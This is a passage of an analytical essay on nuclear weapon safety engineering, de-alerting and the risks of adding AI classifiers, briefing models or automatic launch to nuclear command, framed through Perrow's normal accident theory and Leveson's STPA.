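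Engineers can show by analysis and testing that a single strong link has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, so two independent links should both fail in fewer than one in a million accidents. Confirming the combined rate directly by testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make.

As with backup detectors, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if both links can fail from a shared cause. If one strong link failure in 1,000 had a cause that also disabled the other link, the chance of both failing would double, to about two in a million. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a review for Congress by three physicists, said it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that warheads met the targets.

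Still, the improvement would be large even if the estimates were badly wrong. The United States officially lists 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year. If accidents continued at that rate, each involving four warheads, as at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in 1968, and every warhead met Walske's limit, there would be one accidental nuclear explosion in about 250,000 years. If the true chance were ten times higher, there would be one in about 25,000 years.

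### A more linear weapon

Perrow warned that safeguards are themselves parts that can fail and interact with other parts. Strong links add parts to a warhead, but the barrier removes many of the paths by which a fault elsewhere could reach the detonators. The safeguards work without power or an operator, and a damaged weak link leaves the weapon unable to explode. These changes weaken two of Perrow's marks of complexity, interconnected subsystems and common-mode connections, so the warhead is more linear in the respect that matters most for preventing an accidental nuclear explosion.

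The engineers did this without having to predict every accident. In December 1964 a bomber caught fire in an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang argues that such accidents are why engineers should design around general principles rather than a list of scenarios. A weak link only has to fail before the strong links do, whatever started the fire. This is good evidence that engineers can guard against some interactions they haven't foreseen. It fits better with Perrow's later view, which allowed for redesigning dangerous systems as well as abandoning them.

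The design still depends on understanding the physics. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the weapons laboratories model an explosion in three dimensions for the first time, and Drell and colleagues reported that the older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than previously believed.

The warhead's surroundings also remain complicated. In May 2008 a fire broke out in a Minuteman silo at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, and nobody knew about it for five days. Weaver lists the contributing factors as a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, stale air, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition and a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables. The fire destroyed some of those cables but didn't damage the warhead. Perrow would have recognised this combination of factors, but the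 delay in discovering the fire is equally striking in a nuclear force.

### Known hazards, slow repairs

Sandia had a solution by 1972, but the new safety design first entered the stockpile in 1977, and by 1990 only 52 per cent of American warheads had it. Drell and colleagues found no technical reason for the delay. Bombers on alert carried one of the weapons without it, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A. From 1974 people repeatedly warned that a fire on a bomber could scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The defence secretary had the missiles removed from the alert bombers only in June 1990, after the warnings became public.

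Insensitive high explosive spread more slowly still. The laboratories introduced it in 1979, and a quarter of the stockpile had it by 1990. Setting it off takes an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with 100 for conventional explosive. The main benefit is a lower risk of widespread contamination. If a warhead's explosive detonates, plutonium could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre if it only burns.

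The safer explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive. In 1983 officials chose the conventional kind for the W88, a warhead for Trident submarine missiles. Using the safer explosive would have meant about 10 per cent less range, seven warheads on a missile instead of eight, or somewhat smaller nuclear yields. The warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, which burns a propellant that can detonate. A safer propellant for that stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. The officials judged the danger minor because submarines and their bases are isolated, but the panel wanted the government to review the choice.

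The W88 still uses conventional explosive. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, was told in 2015 to replace the ageing explosive with fresh material. NNSA (2025), the agency that builds American warheads, announced the last upgraded unit in December 2025, 42 years after the original decision. The upgrade also added protection against lightning. The Department of Defense says that all its warheads now meet the criteria for preventing nuclear explosions but acknowledges that designers trade some safety features against performance.

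The government left known hazards in place for years, which supports Sagan's claim that safety competes with other aims. But this history doesn't support the stronger claim that the hazards were beyond repair. The stockpile became safer as the military retired old weapons, and at a 2012 workshop most experts were not greatly worried about warhead safety. That improvement may be hard to maintain. Weaver reports that the laboratories lost much of their experience after designing no new weapons for over a decade, and that younger engineers later had to track down the reasons for old design choices.

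### Coded locks and valid orders

While strong links protect against accidents, coded locks, officially called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), the original order to deploy them came in June 1962, and the first worry was that allies might use American weapons stationed with them. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines also need a code from outside before they can launch.

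The performance of the whole system is harder to judge than that of a strong link. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Bruce Blair's view that protection against unauthorised launch "defies precise estimation" because the command system and the threats to it are so complex. In October 2010 a launch centre at Warren lost contact with its 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists traces the failure to a circuit card installed badly during maintenance. Blair pointed out that during that time the underground launch centres couldn't have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch attempt.

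Coded locks and strong links cannot protect against a valid order given for a bad reason. If a president believes a false alarm and orders an attack, the crews will receive the correct codes and the strong links will let the weapons arm, as designed. The engineering record on warheads, though strong evidence about accidental explosions, is therefore almost no evidence about mistaken launches.

### Safety without failures

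Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a way of analysing the whole system. She and her colleagues argued in a 2009 article that normal accident theory and high reliability theory both confuse safety with reliability. Reliability means that a part does what its designers specified, while safety means that the system doesn't cause losses, such as deaths. A weak link, for example, makes a warhead safer in a fire by making it less reliable.

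A system can also be unsafe when every part is reliable. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief signal that engineers knew to expect. The software followed its specification, which led it to interpret the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked correctly.

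In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test fired what he thought was a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the aircraft's software chose a missile in a better position, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software could do this.

Perrow defined a system accident as several failures interacting, a definition that poorly fits accidents without failures, even though these match the nuclear record well. In 1983 the Soviet satellite was working properly when sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm, and in 1995 the Russian radar correctly detected a real rocket. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety also shows a limit of high reliability theory, because an organisation can carry out a dangerous procedure very reliably, as American bomber crews did when they started their engines in June 1980.

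But Leveson and Perrow are closer than her criticism suggests. Perrow also thought the danger lay in interactions, and the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island is a good example of what she means by inadequate control. In her account, every person or computer in charge of a process acts on a model of how it works and what state it is in. Feedback keeps the model accurate. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong, which leads the person or computer to give a command that would have been safe if the model had been right. Perrow thought certain systems would always produce such surprises, whereas Leveson treats them as control problems that engineers can find and correct.

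### Hazard analysis step by step

Her method, called STPA, goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could cause them, such as an inadvertent launch.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. The drawing includes commanders and operators as well as software.
3. For each command, they ask in what circumstances it would be dangerous.
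4. They search for ways those circumstances could arise, including ones in which nothing fails.
5. They change the design or the procedures to prevent them.

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used the method to look for ways its new system might launch an interceptor by accident. The real design is secret, so Leveson describes a fictional version. One of its commands, "fire enable", makes a launcher ready to accept orders to fire, which is dangerous if there is no threat. The analysts found several ways this could happen:

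- The software normally dropped old radar tracks, but an operator could switch off all the rules for doing so. After that, a single mistaken entry could enable the launcher when there was nothing to shoot at.
- If a launcher switched from simulated to live interceptors during a test, there was a short delay before the fire-control computer learned of it. A test command sent during the delay could reach the live launcher.
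- The commands to enable and disable a launcher travelled on separate channels, so if one was late they could arrive in the wrong order.

In the first two cases, every component works as intended. The second resembles the false alarms that test data caused in 1962 and 1979. Here the analysts found the flaw on paper before it caused an accident, which is impressive because such interactions are hard to foresee, according to normal accident theory.

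Only experience could reveal how many flaws the analysts missed. Leveson, who invented the method, says evaluations have shown it to be much more effective than older techniques, but her 2019 paper gives no figures. An organisation must also act on what analysts find, which did not happen with the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island.

### Leveson's advice on nuclear command

Leveson recommends stripping nuclear command systems to their basics, even if that means losing some functions. She wants engineers to settle what the system must do before they write any code, to use simple hardware instead of software where they can, and to physically isolate critical computers from other networks. She would exclude artificial intelligence altogether, because she thinks nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough. She doubts the Defense Department will show this restraint.

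She objects to careless software more than to software itself. The space shuttle's flight software had remarkably few errors, which she attributes to NASA's close control of its contractors, thorough planning and a stable, expert staff. Limited computer memory helped too, because it stopped people from adding features freely. She also accepts that nuclear systems can't keep avoiding software in critical functions, so she wants better analysis as well as simpler designs.

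Leveson says that the false alarms of the past half-century led to no loss mostly because engineers were so conservative. This is persuasive for modern warheads, but she also cites Palomares and Thule, accidents where no bomb produced a nuclear explosion, and both happened before Sandia developed strong and weak links. Her explanation is less convincing for warning systems, since NORAD's messages in 1980 lacked even a basic error check. The direct links to the sensors were good engineering, but officers also needed time to use them.

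### Adding time

Analysis cannot lengthen a missile's flight time, so if leaders have too little time to discover that a warning is false, the remedy is to loosen the coupling. A government can do this in two main ways. It can give up launch on warning by changing its plans so that it never fires on sensor reports alone, or it can de-alert its weapons by making physical changes that prevent a quick launch.

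Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* summarises a 2015 proposal from a commission led by James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces. The commission wanted the United States and Russia to give up launch on warning immediately and take 20 per cent of their nuclear forces off alert within a year. A hostile article in War on the Rocks described the campaign's physical measures, which included removing warheads from missiles and locking them so that nobody could launch them within 72 hours. *De-alerting*, an encyclopedia article, describes quicker versions. NTI's *Nuclear Disarmament United States* suggests keeping several hundred warheads ready and making the rest slower to launch.

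| Measure | Effect on timing |
|---|---|
| Give up launch on warning | Missiles stay ready, but leaders wait for evidence beyond sensor reports |
| Put heavy barriers on silo lids or alter the firing switches | About 24 hours to restore readiness |
| Lock the missiles | At least 72 hours |
| Move some warheads to a slower second tier | Days or perhaps weeks for those warheads |
| Store bombers' weapons, as the United States has done since 1991 | Readiness within 24 hours instead of 15 minutes |

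People would normally know within an hour of a reported launch whether an attack had taken place, so even quite a short delay could prevent most launches on a false warning. The shortest of the physical delays is much longer than needed for this purpose. Longer delays help with other dangers, such as an unauthorised launch or a leader acting in anger.

### The danger of re-alerting

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that, in a crisis, both sides might rush to make them ready again, and whichever was ahead would be tempted to strike before the other finished. The Obama administration considered de-alerting in 2010 and rejected it for this reason. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) gives the example that Russia might attack American submarines in port, where a few warheads could destroy many of them.

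They nevertheless call the objection a "straw man". The United States and Russia already plan to increase readiness in a crisis by dispersing forces and loading more warheads, so a race could start even from the current posture. FAS's *New Report*, which summarises their study, adds that a race lasting three months would be much better than one lasting three hours.

This reply shows that keeping missiles on alert doesn't prevent such a race, but de-alerting could still make the race worse, because an attacker has more to gain when the other side's weapons cannot be fired. Kristensen and McKinzie concede that the problem is serious when one missile or submarine carries many warheads, since a single attacking warhead could destroy them all. They propose keeping enough submarines hidden at sea to guarantee retaliation, even if those submarines are off alert too. They cite a Defense Department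 report that concluded that even a Russian strike aimed at American leaders could not prevent retaliation, chiefly because of the submarines.

They also point out that governments have taken many weapons off alert since the Cold War without causing instability. These cases are encouraging but limited evidence about a larger change, because both countries kept hundreds of other missiles ready to fire.

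Giving up launch on warning avoids a race to re-alert, because the missiles stay ready. Common Dreams (2015) reports that American and Russian generals believe this would not weaken deterrence, since both countries have forces that could survive a first strike. But other countries cannot see this change of plan. If the United States gave up launch on warning, it would be less likely to launch by mistake, but Russian officers would have no more time than before and no way to check the promise. Satellites can see a barrier on a silo lid, but somebody has to remove it in a crisis. Combining the two measures would bring back some of the problems of each.

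Some opponents of de-alerting want to keep the option of launch on warning, even though they wouldn't want to rely on it. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, they think the option helps deter an attack, and they would reduce the risk of error by adding sensors instead. More sensors would address equipment errors but leave leaders with the same deadline for deciding whether to launch.

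### What deterrence keeps tight

Weaver suggests that designers of nuclear command systems could borrow the fail-safe features of warheads, but it is harder to decide which failure is safe in a command system. A country with thousands of warheads loses little if one won't explode, so designers can make almost any damage disable it. A command system that shut down whenever something was wrong would guard against mistaken launches, but an enemy could stop the country from using its weapons by damaging the system. This is the always/never dilemma again, and the extra channels and backups that designers add to cope with it make the system more complex.

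Coupling varies between types of weapon. Bombers have been less tightly coupled since 1991, and they can be recalled after take-off. Submarines at sea can wait out a false alarm, though the United States still keeps some ready to fire quickly. Missiles in silos remain tightly coupled because of a decision to keep these vulnerable weapons and the option of firing them before they are destroyed. Improving the warheads or the warning computers cannot change that.

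The US government keeps missiles ready to launch on warning because it fears a massive surprise attack. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior US defence official, considers a regional nuclear conflict the greater danger. He called for stronger land, sea and air forces, and did not conclude that the missiles should come off alert. But if he is right, the government is accepting the risks of launch on warning to guard against the lesser danger.

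## How learned components change complexity and coupling

Learned components cannot remove the deadline that launch on warning imposes, but they could change how many false alarms officers see, how well officers understand those alarms and how many minutes leaders have to think. Some analysts believe these changes would make nuclear command safer by Perrow's criteria, while others expect them to make it more complex and more tightly coupled.

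### AI on Perrow's chart

The legal scholar Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria for normal accidents. Many are too opaque for their operators to understand, and they act too fast for people to stop an error in time. He made an exception for uses where people act slowly on the output, such as a court considering a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk, because they have time to notice a mistake.

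The computer scientists Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed about complexity but thought AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few people were connecting one model to another. They expected this to change. They also added two properties to Perrow's scheme, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain the technology, so accidents can start in many places. This property hardly applies to nuclear command. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on data unlike its training examples. It matters a great deal for nuclear warning, because a real attack would be unlike anything on record.

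The two papers disagree about coupling because it depends on what people connect a model to. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs is loosely coupled, but the same classifier would be tightly coupled if its output triggered a weapon. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, therefore recommend analysing an AI together with the system around it, and repeating the analysis for each thing the AI can affect. They rate even a robot vacuum cleaner as a medium risk for system accidents, because its owner cannot predict its path, though it could do little damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires an account of the relevant interactions.

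Bianchi and colleagues also say that abandoning AI is not an option. That may be true of AI in general, but a government can still leave AI out of a particular system, as Leveson recommends for nuclear command.

### Three placements

A learned component could do very different jobs in nuclear command:

- A classifier could sort satellite and radar data and show officers the probability that an object is a missile.
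- A language model could summarise warnings and intelligence for leaders, answer their questions and draft options.
- An automatic launcher could send the launch order or fire missiles when its inputs met some condition, without waiting for a person to decide.

The table below compares each placement with a system run by people and rule-based software. "Raises" means the component strengthens one of Perrow's marks, which makes system accidents more likely. The entries assume that the military adds the component without removing staff, sensors or procedures, and that leaders keep whatever time it saves.

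| Mark | Classifier | Briefing model | Automatic launch | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | | | | |
| Proximity | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Software does not move equipment closer together |
| Common-mode connections | Raises | Raises | Raises | Many sensors, leaders or launchers may depend on one model |
| Interconnected subsystems | Leaves | Raises | Raises | A briefing mixes many sources, and a launcher joins warning to firing |
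| Limited substitutions | Raises | Raises | Raises | Few people could diagnose or repair the model |
| Feedback loops | Leaves | Raises | Raises | Leaders' fears can colour the reports a model summarises, and one country's launch alerts another's sensors |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Raises | Raises | Raises | Retraining to correct one error can change other answers |
| Indirect information | Raises | Raises | Raises | People see a score, a summary or a launch instead of sensor readings |
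| Limited understanding | Raises | Raises | Raises | Nobody can simply read the model's criteria from its numbers |
| **Tight coupling** | | | | |
| No delays | Lowers | Lowers | Raises | Faster analysis gives leaders time, but an automatic launcher does not wait for them |
| Invariant sequences | Leaves | Lowers | Raises | Leaders can question a briefing model in any order |
| One method | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Each component adds a route beside the existing one |
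| Little slack | Lowers | Lowers | Leaves | Software that does routine work frees staff |
| Designed-in buffers | Leaves | Leaves | Raises | Nobody can improvise a check on an automatic launch |
| Designed-in substitutions | Leaves | Leaves | Raises | People can take over from a launcher only if designers provided an override |

On these favourable assumptions, the classifier and the briefing model make nuclear command more complex but loosen its coupling. Automatic launch makes it more complex and, on most marks, more tightly coupled. Its one "lowers" entry reflects the second route to retaliation it provides. A government might want automatic launch for that reason, because a second route helps to meet the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Adding up the entries would be misleading, because Perrow gave the marks no weights and each entry is a judgement.

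Models trained on similar data could misread satellite and radar signals in the same way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors spread faster among similar systems that rely on one another.

Accepting more complexity to loosen coupling might be worthwhile. It depends on how much harder warnings become to understand and whether leaders actually get more time to decide.

### What officers can understand

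After the false alarms of June 1980, engineers could trace the error from a chip to a message to a screen, but a learned component has no faulty line of code to find. Maas points out that operators may not recognise a near accident, because they don't know what one would look like, so they lose the chance to learn from it. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise missiles partly by the terrain around known test sites. It could then give the right answer for years, and nobody would notice the flaw until a missile was launched from somewhere else.

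Splitting the task into stages would help. Bianchi and colleagues note that older translation software worked in several steps with checks between them, whereas newer systems use a single network without those checks. A warning system could use separate components to detect heat, plot a track and estimate a target, so that officers could compare each result with the sensor data. This design may be less accurate. Williams and Yampolskiy report that image classifiers often rely on patterns too subtle for people to see and become less accurate when engineers train them to avoid such patterns.

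Engineers can also add software that explains a model's answers. In one project that Williams and Yampolskiy describe, a simulated household robot explained its failures with about 90 per cent accuracy, which helped inexperienced users correct them. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none, as when conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. An officer with three minutes has little chance of telling whether an explanation is wrong.

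The wording of a display also affects how officers interpret a warning. In 1983 Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only light. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that "flash" would have described the data more accurately. Officers would have to interpret it themselves, which takes longer, but they would be less likely to mistake an inference for an observation.

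Leaders who read a briefing are even further from the sensors. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to predict when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' fears. The program turned these reports into numbers that reinforced those fears. A language model that summarised slanted reports could have the same effect, and its fluent prose might make the slant harder to notice.

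Leaders may not know they are relying on AI. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapon systems will indirectly influence nuclear decisions. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then at least know which parts of a briefing to question, though not whether they were wrong.

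### Which false alarms AI would catch

Supporters of AI in early warning mainly hope it will reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the American company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or search sensor readings for patterns that suggest a fault. Computers don't get tired, and they can examine far more data than an officer can.

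How much this would have helped depends on where each past false alarm began. A well-trained classifier might have recognised the sunlight that triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, but the satellite was new, so there were probably few recordings of such reflections to train it on. A classifier with a catalogue of orbits could probably have identified the satellite that confused the Moorestown operators in 1962 and the falling rocket body that alarmed NORAD in October 1979.

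A classifier would have been less useful against test data. The tape at Moorestown and the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 imitated real attacks, so a classifier might have classified them as real. In June 1980 the sensors had detected nothing, and a device further along the chain produced the false numbers. The officers noticed that the missile counts were changing without a pattern, and software that checks for faulty equipment might have detected this too. The Norwegian rocket in 1995 was real, but the Russian officers lacked the launch notice. No classifier could have worked out the notice from radar data, although software that searched incoming messages might have found it.

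Learned components would therefore probably catch more of the false alarms caused by nature than of those that start inside the warning system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, applies to AI Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety, under which a more accurate component does not necessarily make the system safer.

A government might also use a better classifier to miss fewer attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. Lowering any classifier's threshold for reporting an attack catches more real missiles but also produces more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about failing to detect a surprise attack. Two countries with the same software could therefore choose different thresholds.

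Police face recognition with a low match threshold can produce far more false alarms than correct matches. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) cites 15 deployments in South Wales that found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms. He thought careful human checks could make such a system reliable at a public event, but not for a lone officer confronting someone who might be armed. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. Nuclear warning crews are far better prepared than that lone officer, but they have only three or four minutes to assess a warning.

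### Attacks that nobody has recorded

A model can learn what a launch looks like from recordings of the many missiles and space rockets that countries have launched, but nobody has recorded the start of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Horowitz and colleagues say there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs that a country is about to launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Without such data, a learned component could at best report that something was unusual. More data on military movements might not help, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one that fears a strike and is getting ready to launch under attack.

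AI has limited room to provide earlier warning, because satellites can already detect a launch within seconds. A much earlier warning would have to come from predicting the launch, and prediction would be least reliable in a crisis, when both sides move their forces for defensive reasons.

A model trained on simulated attacks will learn what its designers imagined an attack would look like, and an enemy would have good reason to attack differently. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests and real use.

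Human officers have no experience of nuclear attacks either, and they also train on simulations. But Petrov drew on general knowledge when he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and a classifier trained only on sensor data has no such knowledge. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about strategy might raise the same doubt, so the lack of real attacks to learn from is a weaker objection to using learned components for briefings than for sensor classification.

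### Retraining and experience

A system's complexity can change. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a process that baffles a new operator can seem linear with experience. They use the term "knowledge gap" for the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. Warning officers can narrow this gap by learning a system's quirks over the years, but retraining a component may suddenly change its quirks.

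NORAD held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979. If a new classifier handled 78 such cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After ten years and 780 cases without a mistake, that upper limit would fall to about 0.4 per cent. But if engineers retrained the classifier every year, officers would never have more than a year's experience of the version in use. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running each new version on recordings of old cases. However, they would learn little about how it handles new kinds of case, and they may have trained it on the same recordings.

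Components that keep learning while in service raise another problem. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", which engineers discovered in industrial controllers that adjust themselves. During a long stable period, such a controller's estimates drift because its input varies too little, until the machinery suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies better data, and the controller recovers. A warning system that adjusted itself through decades of peace might drift in a similar way, and might not receive varied input until a crisis.

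Leaving software unchanged has its own dangers, even when it is done as a precaution to stop a component from learning in service. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error in the Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. The article argues that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause and had a repair available. It recommends developing military software in repeated rounds with the people who will use it.

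That advice is compatible with concern about retraining if most of the rounds take place before the software enters service, though some faults will still appear only in use. In rule-based software like the Patriot's, an engineer can usually correct one calculation without changing the rest. Correcting a learned component is riskier because retraining may change answers that were already right.

### Slack and backups

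The table's entries on slack and substitution depend on the military keeping its staff and older methods. If a classifier led it to employ fewer officers, coupling would tighten because fewer people could step in when something went wrong.

Williams and Yampolskiy name four things that determine whether people can intervene in time: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how much of the system's state they can see, how closely they are watching, and whether they can correct the problem. A warning officer who doubts a classifier has a few minutes, can check the sensor data directly, and can say that the report is false. An automatic launch might leave only seconds, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. On their risk chart, adapted from earlier work, systems with both high coupling and complex interactions get the worst rating, "catastrophic".

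They also warn that as software does more of the work, operators become less attentive and less able to take over. They recommend a backup without AI wherever people could not easily correct the AI or take it offline. In nuclear warning, this would mean keeping the rule-based software and the direct sensor displays, and having officers use them often enough to stay skilled with them.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest a buffer that is easier to add: requiring a person's confirmation before software acts. This loosens coupling if the person has enough time and evidence to refuse, but if they have neither, it only adds a step to the sequence.

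### Where the saved minutes go

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, processing and assessing a warning takes up to four minutes, and the president then has at most twelve to decide. If AI cut those four minutes to one, the president could have fifteen. Lewis estimates that the president really has only two or three minutes, in which case three more would roughly double the time. Horowitz and colleagues accept that automation can give leaders more time in this way, but add that a process with fewer steps may also have fewer safeguards.

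Leaders might use the minutes AI saves to extend launch on warning to attacks that now arrive too quickly, instead of taking longer to decide. Warning, briefing and launch take about 15 minutes even with no time for a decision, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive just as quickly. The president therefore could not order a launch in time. If AI saved three minutes, a launch would become just possible, and the president could face a three-minute decision that today's slower procedures rule out.

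Military institutions also have strong reasons to use any time AI saves to act faster. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, quotes a Pentagon strategy that describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins" and says the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He also argues that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors that would quickly become public in civilian life. The strategy covers military AI in general and sets no nuclear timetable, so it is better evidence of institutional habits than of nuclear plans.

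Automatic retaliation could give leaders time in another way. Former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues say Perimeter was meant to assure Soviet leaders that their forces would retaliate even if an attack killed the leaders. They would then feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. This is the best argument for automatic retaliation on Perrow's terms, because it loosens the coupling at the point of decision. But automatic retaliation also adds another dangerous system. Even Perimeter reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

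Submarines that can survive an attack provide similar assurance without automatic launch. The argument is therefore strongest for a country that has no such submarines or doubts its own would survive. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with insecure arsenals to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation.

AI is a weak way to gain time compared with measures governments already have. Faster analysis might add a few minutes, while heavy barriers on silo lids would add about a day. AI's advantage is that a government could adopt it without giving up the option of launching quickly, but keeping that option also makes the extra minutes insecure.

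### Fewer alarms and more trust

Better discrimination between real attacks and false alarms could make nuclear command less safe if officers came to trust the remaining alarms too much. The following numbers are hypothetical. An "accepted" false alarm is one that officers report as a real attack, although others might still stop it.

| | Before the classifier | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|
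| False alarms a year | 100 | 10 |
| Share that officers wrongly accept | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Accepted false alarms a year | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The classifier removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, yet officers accept one every two years instead of one every ten. If *N* is the number of false alarms a year and *a* is the share accepted, the classifier reduces accepted false alarms only if

*a*<sub>after</sub> / *a*<sub>before</sub> < *N*<sub>before</sub> / *N*<sub>after</sub>.

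If false alarms fall tenfold, the number accepted as real stays the same if the share accepted rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In the example, the share rises fiftyfold, to 5 per cent, so the number accepted increases fivefold. Studies of automation bias in other settings make some increase in trust plausible, but they don't show how large it would be among nuclear warning crews.

Even sensible officers might reach the break-even point, where they accept as many false alarms as they did without the classifier. If the classifier still passes every real attack, each remaining alarm is about ten times as likely to be real as before, though the chance may still be tiny. Officers who became ten times as willing to believe an alarm would be responding in proportion to the evidence.

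The kind of false alarm the classifier removes also matters. Suppose officers would never have believed 90 of the original 100, and all the danger came from the other ten. A classifier that removed only those 90 would save a lot of work but prevent no mistakes, and it would take away much of the officers' practice at recognising false alarms. A classifier that removed only the ten convincing ones would be far more valuable, even though it would reduce the number of false alarms by just 10%.

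The condition leaves out missed attacks, which a government would also have to count. It still explains why a lower false alarm rate alone does not show that a warning system has become safer. To find out, a military would have to test officers and software together in exercises that include convincing false alarms.

### Checking designs with AI

AI carries less risk if engineers check its output before it affects a live system. Shanahan sees clear value and minimal risk in some behind-the-scenes uses, including warhead design and weapon safety and security. Engineers could also use AI to look for design flaws in warning and command systems. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that people make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions during concept development, so finding flaws at that stage could prevent many later problems.

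*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends Leveson's method of hazard analysis for risks that arise from interactions. The method requires engineers to imagine how each command could become dangerous, which is slow work. A language model could speed it up by suggesting thousands of combinations for them to try in a simulator. A bad suggestion would waste some of their time, and a missed flaw would leave the design no worse than before, as long as the engineers searched as carefully as they would have without the model.

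AI could also help prove software correct. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input, while testing tries only some of them. Such proofs are laborious to write by hand, but a language model can draft one and a separate program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the model. The finished system would contain ordinary, readable code and no learned component.

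NORAD's test messages show what this could achieve. Engineers could have specified that changing a single character must never turn a test message into a warning. The format used in 1980 would have failed that requirement, because changing a zero to a 2 was enough to report missiles. Trying to prove that the format met the requirement would have exposed the flaw before the chip failed.

But a proof covers only the interactions that someone thought to write down, so it can miss the unforeseen ones that Perrow's theory is about. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, met its specification and still caused the crash. AI could help by suggesting missing requirements, though nobody could be sure that the list was complete. Even so, this is the most convincing way for AI to make nuclear command more linear, because it can remove hidden interactions without adding an opaque part to the live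 system.

Dietterich also proposes using AI during operations to watch for anomalies and near misses. Even software that only logged and sorted false data would have improved on NORAD's record-keeping before June 1980. Maas extends Perrow's warning about added safeguards to monitors and automatic fail-safes. This objection applies much less to a monitor that writes reports for engineers than to one that can block a warning.

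### Central and local control

AI might seem to remove the conflict Perrow saw between central control and local freedom. Software could report the detailed condition of every sensor to commanders within seconds, so the people with authority would also have local knowledge. Alternatively, a copy of the same model at each site could react to local conditions while following central policy. High reliability theorists give this role to a shared culture.

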